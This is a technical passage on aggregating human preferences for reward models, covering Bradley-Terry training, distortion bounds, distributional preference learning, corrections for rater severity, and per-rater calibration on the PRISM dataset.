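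When a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, percentiles change quickly in the middle and slowly at the ends. If the utilities average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, raising a response from 5 to 6 moves it up 19 percentile points, while raising it from 8 to 9 moves it up about 4. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives less weight to extreme opinions than squared error does. It would rank the Pell Grant answers from the previous section in the same order as the median, because four of the five students prefer the answer that leaves the grant out.

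### When the two orders agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which the Borda count and the mean rank responses in the same order. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The two orders match if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and all follow the same distribution, and if that distribution satisfies a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions meet. These conditions describe raters who share one opinion and make random errors of similar size on every response.

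The 60/40 example breaks the condition. The majority's deviations from the average are +2 for A and −1.6 for B, and the minority's are −3 and +2.4, so an annotator's deviation on A predicts their deviation on B. Real disagreements over values probably look more like this than like random error. The condition also breaks when deviations differ in size between responses, and they may be far larger for a reply on a political question than for one that gives the boiling point of water.

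A strict rater, who scores every response low, also breaks it. This does no harm if every rater scores every response, because a constant offset lowers all the means equally and cancels out of every comparison.

### Average utility from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including Bradley-Terry training, can always recover the order of the means from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. The 60/40 example shows why. If the ratings are true utilities, the original raters and the raters with the compressed scale produce the same comparisons, yet B has the higher mean in the first group and A has the higher mean in the second. Any method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore be wrong about at least one of the groups.

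This proof assumes that people always pick the answer they value more. Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency can reveal how strongly people prefer an answer, because they waver more when two answers seem close. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with one scale point worth one unit. The majority, who rate A one point higher, then pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority, who rate B eight points higher, almost always pick B. A wins about 0.6 × 0.73 = 44% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training ranks B first, as the mean does. A would rank first again if the majority picked it more than about 83% of the time.

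Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose under this kind of random choice. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of what people value and the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can end up with as little as half the achievable average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time.

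If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This comes to about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. The worst case involves a small group that values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, and a large group that slightly prefers everything else. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so the data contain no clue to which response the small group needs. The cause is the flattening of the σ curve: beyond a certain point, caring more about a response hardly changes how often someone picks it.

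Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound exactly. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average, instead of giving each response a single score.

The results for reinforcement learning are worse when a penalty or limit keeps the language model close to its starting point. The distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with β, because the reward model may fit common pairs well at the expense of a rare pair that matters. If the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large. Gölz and colleagues point out that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by users' comparisons, uses the same kind of fit and deliberately samples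 new and highly ranked models more often.

These figures are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the outcome on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have given 28% more average utility than Nash learning did. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups reduced this figure to 8%. In the 60/40 example, a system that knew which group a user belonged to could give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, which is higher than the average for either answer alone. This requires group information in both training and use.

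Asking each person for more comparisons can also help, because with enough repeated choices from one person, a developer could estimate how strongly that person prefers each response. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains why adding more people cannot substitute for this. A single comparison from each of many people reveals how often one option wins on average, but not the average difference in utility.

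### Asking how much a difference matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should collect intensity directly. Their concern arises even with a single rater. Correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling error each count as one win, so comparisons can't show which improvement a model should put first when it cannot make both. They had five raters state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained with squared error on the difference between two scores:

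$$\bigl(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\bigr)^2,$$

where w is the amount a rater would pay to get y′ in place of y. A rater's offset cancels because the loss uses only a difference, while the strength of the preference remains.

In one experiment, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The raters reported that naming an amount slowed each judgment by roughly 6–10%.

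Measuring preferences in money does not make them fully comparable across people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which treats everyone's typical preference as equally strong. If the raters in the 60/40 example judged only those two answers, this kind of rescaling would make the minority's eight-point gap equal to the majority's one-point gap, and A would rank first again. Income also affects the amounts, and the student who most needs to hear about the Pell Grant may be the one who can pay least. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem because they aim to capture the developer's own preferences, not to combine those of different people.

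Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether to seek average utility at all. They argue that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Like rejection sampling, this depends only on the order of the scores, so they judge a reward model by how often it orders pairs correctly and the system by how often its responses win. They also prove that ordering pairs well does not guarantee a high average reward. In the 60/40 example, A is the better answer by their standard, but B could be better by Whitfill and Slocum's. Which standard is better depends on whether a gap of eight points from one person and a gap of one point from another measure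 the same thing.

### Misreporting in comparisons

Raters cannot exaggerate a plain comparison, but they can lie about which response they prefer. Lying doesn't help them when there are only two responses, but it can when there are three or more. Voting theorists have long known this about the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry training creates the same incentive.

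Suppose all raters agree that C is the worst of three answers, A, B and C, but 60% prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A.

| Reports | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| The 40% claim to prefer C to A | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

The minority reports its true preference between A and B, and wins by lying only about A and C. The lie lowers A's count without raising C's enough for C to win. The resulting comparisons are identical to those in the earlier example, where the minority honestly ranked C between A and B, so a developer could not use the data to tell the two cases apart.

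To use this tactic, raters need to know which answers are close rivals and see the rival paired with something worse. A hired rater who judges one pair per prompt can't use it, but an organized group that rates many responses on a public platform might be able to.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In the simpler version, the model predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s for each response. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

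$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A wide curve indicates that people disagree about the response or judge it by different criteria. The other version, called categorical, predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores and so does not assume a bell shape.

In their 2023 experiment, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion was supposed to be the hidden context, but the prompts revealed it because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

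They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts where the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is pair accuracy on ordinary helpfulness data.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
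|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the mean of the predicted range of scores did worse on jailbreaks than a standard reward model. The improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile, which penalizes responses whose range extends to very low scores. Harmful but helpful responses had wide ranges because helpfulness raised their scores and harmfulness lowered them.

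The researchers also used the predicted ranges to detect hidden context across the whole dataset. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, with the rest due to hidden context. For the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the mixed data, but their values differ so much that a single r² would be hard to interpret without a comparison.

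The method still learns from comparisons, so the limits described above still apply. In the 60/40 example, the bell-curve model matches A's 60% share whenever the gap between the means is about a quarter of the combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10, and in both cases A has the higher mean, although B's true average is higher. Data on more responses can narrow down the spread, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curves and on treating the two responses' scores as independent, even though one person judged both. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the predicted ranges are accurate.

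Ranking by a low percentile is also a choice about whose judgment counts. It suits judging harmful content, where a serious objection from a few people may be enough to reject a response. Ranking X, Y and Z by a low percentile of their true utilities would reverse the order of the means. The lowest utility is 0 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z, so X would come last even though 60% of people value it at 10.

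## Strict and lenient raters in OpenAI's summarization data

A strict rater does no harm if every rater scores every response. In most datasets, however, only one or a few people score each response, so what the reward model learns depends on which raters scored which responses.

Suppose a developer collects ratings for answers to tax questions and recipe requests, and every answer deserves a 5. A strict rater scores all the tax answers and gives each one a 4, while a lenient rater scores all the recipes and gives each one a 6. A model trained on these ratings with squared error will wrongly score recipes 2 points higher than tax answers. More ratings from the same two people, divided in the same way, would not change the gap. Testing on such ratings would not reveal the error either, because the model's predictions of 4 and 6 would match them exactly.

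Now suppose the developer flips a coin to decide which of the two raters scores each answer. Every rating is still a point too high or too low, but both kinds of answer average about 5. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points with 100 answers of each kind, and about 0.014 with 10,000. Random assignment turns the raters' difference in severity into random error, which averages out with more data. But the measured loss gets worse, because the correct prediction of 5 is a point away from every rating.

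Developers may have good reasons not to assign raters at random. An accountant can probably judge tax answers better than a cook can. But if accountants are also stricter, their severity is confounded with the subject, so developers cannot separate the two effects using the data.

If the model lowers the scores of all tax answers equally, the false gap does not change how they rank against each other, but it does distort comparisons across prompts. For example, a developer who kept only responses scoring above 5 for further training would keep all the recipes and none of the tax answers. The error can also spread to other prompts. If tax answers often recommend consulting a professional, the model may learn to give lower scores to any answer with that advice, including medical answers.

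### The many-facet Rasch model

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish propose estimating each rater's severity and adjusting the scores to remove its effect. They use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989 to analyze judged examinations. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, most serious uses of the model's software by 2009 were in medicine, where raters act as independent experts. Essay-grading programs instead try to train raters to be interchangeable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that AI developers often hire smaller and less well-trained groups of raters than testing companies do, so a few unusual raters can greatly affect the labels.

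For response n, quality dimension i (such as accuracy), rater j and score k, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)}=q_n-d_i-c_j-t_{jk}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of a score over the one just below it, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On the right, q is the quality of the response, d is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, c is the rater's severity, and t is that rater's threshold between the two scores.

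Suppose the quality is 1 and both the difficulty and the threshold are 0. A rater with a severity of 0 is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either, and a rater with a severity of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to give the lower one.

Because severity acts on the log-odds, its effect in points depends on the quality of the response. On a seven-point scale whose thresholds are one unit apart and centered on zero, one unit of severity lowers the expected rating of a middling response from 4.0 to 3.0, but that of an excellent response only from 6.8 to 6.5. Adding a fixed number of points to every score from a strict rater would therefore overcorrect near the top of the scale.

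Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality, a rater's tendency to give middle scores, by the standard deviation of the rater's thresholds. If the thresholds lie far apart, a response has to be much better to get the next score, so most of the rater's scores stay in the middle.

Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. At those values, the model's predicted total score for each response and each rater equals the observed total, much as Bradley-Terry training matches each response's predicted total wins to its actual total. According to Winsteps, the fit uses only the ratings that exist, so not every rater has to score every response.

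### Overlap between raters

No statistical model could correct the tax and recipe ratings, because two explanations fit them perfectly. Every answer may deserve a 5, with the tax rater a point too strict and the recipe rater a point too lenient. Or tax answers may deserve a 4 and recipes a 6, with both raters unbiased. A developer who subtracted each rater's average would assume the first explanation, and would erase a real difference if the second were true.

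A single answer scored by both raters could help to show whether the gap in their scores comes from their severity or from the quality of the answers each one scored. If one gives the shared answer a 4 and the other a 6, their severities differ by 2 points, which accounts for the whole gap. If both give it a 5, the gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Raters can also overlap indirectly, since the model can compare A with C through B when A and B share some answers and B and C share others.

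Real raters are inconsistent, so a reliable estimate requires more than one shared response. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, with overlap across the whole pool. Adding raters to a group does not connect it to other groups unless someone outside the group scores the same responses.

Even with plenty of overlap, the model estimates severity only relative to a reference point, so overlap within a pool of raters cannot reveal that the whole pool is too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI systems that grade essays, used the pooled human score as its zero. Its conclusions about severity held under other reference points, except for where zero fell.

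### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the model on ratings from the OpenAI summarization project described in the opening section. OpenAI collected these ratings to evaluate finished systems on news articles, and trained its reward model on comparisons instead. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the article, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

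Many summaries had only one rater, but 371 had at least two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on these with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time and came within a point of each other 77.4% of the time. Kappa is still low partly because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often have agreed by chance.

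Most raters had severity estimates near zero. Three of the fifteen (Raters 2, 6 and 8) were consistently lenient, and another three (Raters 4, 10 and 12) were mostly severe. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality, a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale, on many of the systems.

A rater's severity and centrality also varied with the system that wrote the summary, which suggests that severity is not a fixed habit. Small samples probably explain some of the variation, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that many of the centrality estimates may be noisy for this reason.

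### Rankings before and after correction

T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries, had the highest average rating of the language models. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries came second, and a model of the same size trained with human feedback came third. After correction with the many-facet model, the third-place model and another trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages misrepresented the systems. They found that the raters of the larger human-feedback model were severe and kept to the middle of the scale.

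Rater severity may not explain the whole change. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted an intermediate statistical model with no terms for individual raters, the larger human-feedback model had already moved from third to second.

The assignment of raters should also have limited the effect. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If everyone had done so, each system would have had the same mix of strict and lenient raters, and the strict ones would have lowered all the averages about equally. But coverage was less complete, since 6,312 ratings of 639 articles come to about ten per article.

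The corrected scores are also hard to compare across systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to fit all the systems in one model, but the data could not determine its parameters, so they fitted each system separately. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparing systems requires an assumption about whether one system's raters were stricter than another's, which the correction was meant to measure.

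The scores may also reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a summary influences every score they give it. Each rater scored a summary on four dimensions, and the scores were closely related. The dimensions may share one underlying quality, or raters may have formed one impression and repeated it four times. In the second case, the many-facet model would count one impression as four pieces of evidence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found little sign of problematic dependence between the dimensions, but say that four dimensions are too few for a firm conclusion. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

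The many-facet model can also overstate the precision of its estimates. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, show that it treats several ratings of one exam answer as independent evidence about the student. With enough raters, the model would appear to measure a student's ability perfectly from a handful of answers. Similarly, a hundred ratings of one summary reveal a lot about that summary but little about the system that wrote it. Patz and colleagues cite simulations in which the reported uncertainty was already too small with two raters per answer. Their alternative treats raters' scores as imperfect readings of an unobserved ideal rating for each answer, so adding raters cannot make up for having too few answers.

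### Training on corrected scores

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did not retrain a reward model, so their results do not show whether correcting for severity would improve one. A developer could replace each rating with the estimated quality q and then train with squared error as usual. Rater identities would be needed only for the correction.

The closest evidence comes from automated essay scoring, which also trains a model to predict human ratings. Wind's *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* studied scoring models trained on ratings from a large writing assessment and found that they may reproduce their raters' severity or centrality. KAKEN's *Robust automated essay scoring method integrating deep neural networks*, the summary of a Japanese research project, reports that accuracy drops when a few raters from a larger pool grade each essay and the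 model trains on the raw scores. It therefore proposes correcting the scores with a rater model first. Reward models may well have the same problem, and because they cover far more varied prompts than an essay test does, severity has more ways to become confounded with subject matter.

### Differences within a prompt

If one rater scores all the responses to a prompt, a developer can remove the rater's offset without estimating it. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of training on ratings. Value regression is ordinary squared error on each rating. Value-difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, with ratings s and s′, and predicts the difference between the ratings:

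$$\bigl([r(x,y)-r(x,y')]-[s-s']\bigr)^2 .$$

Whitfill and Slocum used the same loss with amounts of money instead of differences in ratings. Lee and colleagues assume that the average rating has the form f(x,y) + b(x), where f is the part the model should learn and b is a shift that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one rating from another for the same prompt removes b. If a strict rater gives three responses 3, 4 and 5, and a lenient rater gives three equally good responses 5, 6 and 7, the differences are the same.

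The developer can train on all the differences within a prompt without forming pairs. The equivalent method is to subtract the prompt's average error from the model's error on each response and square the result.

Whether the offset cancels depends on how the developer assigned the raters:

| Who scores what | Training on ratings | Training on differences |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per prompt, chosen at random | Random error | Offset cancels |
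| One rater per prompt, chosen by subject | False gaps between subjects | Offset cancels |
| Different raters within a prompt, chosen at random | Random error | Random error |
| Different raters within a prompt, chosen by which system wrote the response | False gaps between systems | False gaps between systems |

As an example of the third row, suppose one response is a point better than another, and the developer flips a coin for each response to choose between a strict rater, who scores a point too low, and a lenient rater, who scores a point too high. A quarter of the time, the strict rater gets the better response and the lenient rater gets the worse one, so the worse one is rated higher. The rating difference still averages 1 point, so value-difference regression learns the right gap given enough data. If the developer converts the ratings into comparisons, the better response wins 75%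 of them, and Bradley-Terry training gives it a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. It would learn the same lead for any true gap between 0 and 2 points, because the worse response would still win only when it gets the lenient rater and the better one gets the strict rater.

The case in the last row is the most harmful. If strict raters score one system's responses and lenient raters score another's, a false gap between the systems appears within every prompt. Subtraction cannot remove this gap, so the developer would have to estimate how strict each rater is from responses that more than one rater scored.

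Subtraction also leaves differences in slope, which need a separate correction that is tested on the PRISM ratings in the next case. It also discards real differences between prompts along with the false ones. If every answer to a tax question is bad, subtracting their ratings removes that information. As with Bradley-Terry training, a score is then meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

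### Less bias but sometimes more variance

Removing the prompt term can make the remaining estimates less precise. Suppose the model has to learn whether citing sources improves an answer, and almost every answer cites sources on some prompts while almost none do on others. Value regression can compare ratings between the two groups of prompts, which works well if no offset separates them. Value-difference regression can learn only from prompts that have both kinds of answer, which may be rare.

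Lee and colleagues derive bounds on the error for linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the squared error in predicted differences within a prompt are

$$\text{value regression:}\quad B+\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2},$$

$$\text{value-difference regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

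Here N is the number of ratings, σ² is the variance of their random error, and R is the largest possible rating. The model has d adjustable weights, of which at most $d_C$ affect differences within a prompt. B is the error caused by the prompt term. It is zero if the linear model can represent the true ratings; otherwise, part of it remains however many ratings the developer collects. The α terms become large when informative responses are rare. In the example of cited sources, $\alpha_C$ would be much larger than $\alpha_0$ because few prompts contain both kinds of answer. The bounds apply only once there are enough prompts, and because they are upper limits, they do not determine exactly where one method overtakes the other.

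Lee and colleagues looked for that point in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Responses came in two kinds, one rarer than the other within each prompt. The researchers varied the share of the rarer kind and the size of the prompt term, then measured regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so positive numbers mean that training on differences did better. The size of the prompt term is relative to the true signal, whose typical size is 1.

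| Share of rarer kind | No prompt term | Prompt term 0.25 | Prompt term 0.5 | Prompt term 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0019 | +0.0090 | +0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

When the rarer kind never appears, differences contain no information about which kind is better, and value regression does much better. When the rarer kind has a 2% share, value regression's advantage falls to 0.004, even though only about 8% of the true signal lies in differences within prompts. At that share, using differences does slightly better if the prompt term is a quarter the size of the signal. In this simulation, using differences unnecessarily does little harm as long as both kinds appear, and much less than ignoring a large prompt term.

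The prompt term does almost no harm when the two kinds of response are equally common on every prompt. The term is then unrelated to the kind of response, so value regression does not attribute the effect of one to the other. Random assignment protects against a strict rater for the same reason.

A developer usually does not know how large the prompt term is, so Lee and colleagues also trained on a mixture of the two losses, choosing the weights that best predicted differences on held-out prompts. The mixture performed close to the better of the two methods whenever the rarer kind appeared at all. When it never appeared, the held-out differences could not reveal the problem either.

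In a more realistic experiment, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from a small Llama model to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, using up to 512 labeled responses per prompt, and had each scorer pick the best response to each of the other 200. Each of three runs used labels from a different existing reward model. With 64 or more labeled responses per prompt, value-difference regression had lower regret in all three runs. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

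A further test on mathematics problems used comparisons derived from numerical scores instead of the score differences themselves. With a linear scorer, training on comparisons solved 16 of 100 problems and value regression solved 15. With a small neural network, the totals were 13 and 10. Each result came from a single run, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

These experiments provide little evidence of how much human raters' severity harms a reward model. Each run used labels from one reward model, so there were no strict and lenient raters to tell apart. Also, the clear advantage of differences appeared at 64 responses per prompt, far more than the four to nine that InstructGPT's raters ranked at a time. HelpSteer2 allows a more direct test because people both rated and compared the same responses.

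## Individual use of a 0 to 100 scale in the PRISM dataset

Training on differences within a prompt removes a rater's offset but not the slope, and the resulting model's scores do not predict anyone's rating. A developer who knows which rater gave each rating can instead estimate and correct for both the offset and the slope. PRISM makes this possible because Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a pseudonymous rater ID.

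### Ratings of answers to the raters' own prompts

PRISM's 1,500 raters wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each rater to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer on the slider described in the opening section. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, writing two responses per turn for the rater to score. The researchers deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good. The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses from 8,011 conversations.

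Kirk and colleagues warn that slider scores are noisier within each person than comparisons are. They ranked the 21 models by how often raters scored one model above another, with a tie threshold of five points. Offsets cannot affect this ranking, but slopes can, because a rater who spreads scores over only a few points produces more ties.

It is hard to tell from the scores alone how someone uses the scale. A rater whose scores all lie between 85 and 95 may be reluctant to use the rest of the slider, or may have received only good answers. Kirk and colleagues note that the responses in a conversation may all be very good, all be very poor, or be easy to tell apart.

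### How closely prompts depend on the rater

Because raters wrote their own prompts, each response has only one rater. As in the previous section's tax and recipe example, this makes a rater's severity hard to separate from the quality of the responses. The problem is worst if different people ask about systematically different things.

Raters from different demographic groups asked about somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a rater's demographics predicted the topic, after accounting for the type of conversation. About 11% of the effects they estimated were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and people born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Refusals lowered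 scores, so if models refuse more often on abortion than on travel, people who ask about abortion will give lower ratings without being any stricter.

However, the link between raters and topics is weak. In 84% of the groups of closely similar prompts, the raters were at least as demographically mixed as they would be under random sampling. For example, one group of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Kirk and colleagues also treat the choice of models for the opening prompt as random, and the average rater scored 14 of the 21 models, so few raters should have seen much better models than others did at that stage. The same can't be assumed of later turns, because each rater's favorite model wrote all the responses. A developer could estimate offsets from opening answers only, but would then have fewer ratings per person.

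### A line for each rater

PEBS, Raj's method, begins with one reward model for everyone. Raj fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21,474 pairs of PRISM responses, and it reached a pair accuracy of 64.00% on another 5,402 pairs from raters who had supplied none of the training data. This model then stays fixed. For each rater j, Raj fits a straight line from the model's score $r_i$ for response i to the rating $s_{ji}$:

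$$s_{ji}=a_j\,r_i+b_j+\text{error}.$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the rater's slope and offset. In effect, comparisons determine how the model orders responses, and squared error on the ratings then determines how each rater's scale relates to that order.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, since a rater who happened to receive two refusals would look severe. Fitting one line to everyone avoids this but ignores real differences between people. PEBS takes a weighted average of the two, a technique called shrinkage because it pulls each individual estimate toward the population's:

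$$b_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_j\,b_j+(1-\omega_j)\,b_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and $V_j$ is the variance of the error in this rater's estimated offset. With more ratings, $V_j$ shrinks and the weight $\omega_j$ moves toward 1, so the weighting barely changes the rater's own estimate. To estimate τ², Raj subtracts the average $V_j$ from the variance of the fitted offsets, because part of that variance comes from estimation error. Raj treats the slopes the same way.

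On PRISM, τ² for offsets is 115.7, so raters' baselines have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. The error on a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Raj centers each rater's reward scores before fitting, so the offset equals the rater's mean rating and $V_j$ equals 23.5² divided by the rater's number of ratings.

Suppose the population offset is 60 and a rater has given ten ratings with a mean of 80. Then $V_j$ is 552/10 = 55.2, and the weight on the rater's mean is 115.7/(115.7 + 55.2) = 0.677. The shrunken offset is 0.677 × 80 + 0.323 × 60 = 73.5. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of ratings with the same mean.

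| Ratings from this rater | Weight on the rater's own mean | Shrunken offset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 65.9 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 73.5 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 78.3 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 79.4 |

In Raj's data, each rater gave between 6 and 144 ratings. Slopes vary less between raters, with a variance of 26.2, so their estimates shrink more. When a rater has scored ten responses whose reward scores have a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the rater's own slope is only 0.32.

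A low fitted slope can mean that a rater uses little of the scale or that they rank responses differently from the shared reward model. Rater C in the opening section, whose scores all lay between 44 and 56, had a slope of 4. But if the reward model scores four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a rater gives them 10, 90, 90 and 10, the slope is zero even though the ratings span 80 points. Raj finds that slopes on PRISM differ mainly because raters' values differ, and much less because their ratings are noisy.

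### Errors on held-out ratings

Raj tested four ways of predicting ratings for 1,394 raters who had each given at least six ratings. Raj split each rater's ratings into five parts, fitted the lines on four parts and predicted the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been predicted once. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the scale.

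| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Knowing who the rater is reduces the error by about two points. Most of that reduction comes from fitting a separate line for each rater. Shrinkage adds another 0.4 points and makes the separate fits more accurate for 77.3% of raters. But an error of 23 points remains, so differences in offset and slope explain only a small part of why a person's ratings are hard to predict.

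Correcting raters' offsets alone reduces the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting slopes alone. The benefit of correcting offsets remains even if the reward model's scores are shuffled at random, because it comes from knowing each rater's average. Using only each rater's mean rating, shrunk toward the overall mean, would therefore capture most of the gain.

Part of the gain may come from differences between conversations rather than between raters. Ratings from one conversation share a topic and, after the first turn, a model. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so a fitted offset can pick up the quality of that conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement fell from 8.58% to 5.88%, and the improvement from offsets alone fell to 4.70%. P-GenRM, a more elaborate method that groups raters into learned types, achieved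 8.13% on this stricter test. PEBS achieved a 7.55% improvement when fitted on each rater's earlier ratings and tested on the later ones.

Raj also applied PEBS to PluriHarms, in which 100 people gave 15,000 harmfulness ratings on 150 prompts. These totals imply that everyone rated every prompt, so the offsets cannot come from raters seeing different content. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, which suggests that stable differences between raters are not just a product of PRISM's self-chosen prompts. A high offset on PluriHarms may still reflect a broad view of what counts as harm rather than a habit with the slider. Correcting only offsets or only slopes made the predictions worse on PluriHarms, unlike on PRISM.

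### Why the order of responses stays the same

Fitting individual lines does not help the reward model pick the better of two responses. Multiplying by a positive slope and adding a constant preserves order, so $a_j r_1+b_j$ is greater than $a_j r_2+b_j$ exactly when $r_1$ is greater than $r_2$. Pair accuracy was 0.6834 both with one line for everyone and with shrunken individual lines. One rater out of 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the figure. For the same reason, PEBS cannot change which response a developer keeps in rejection sampling when one rater's line applies to all the candidates.

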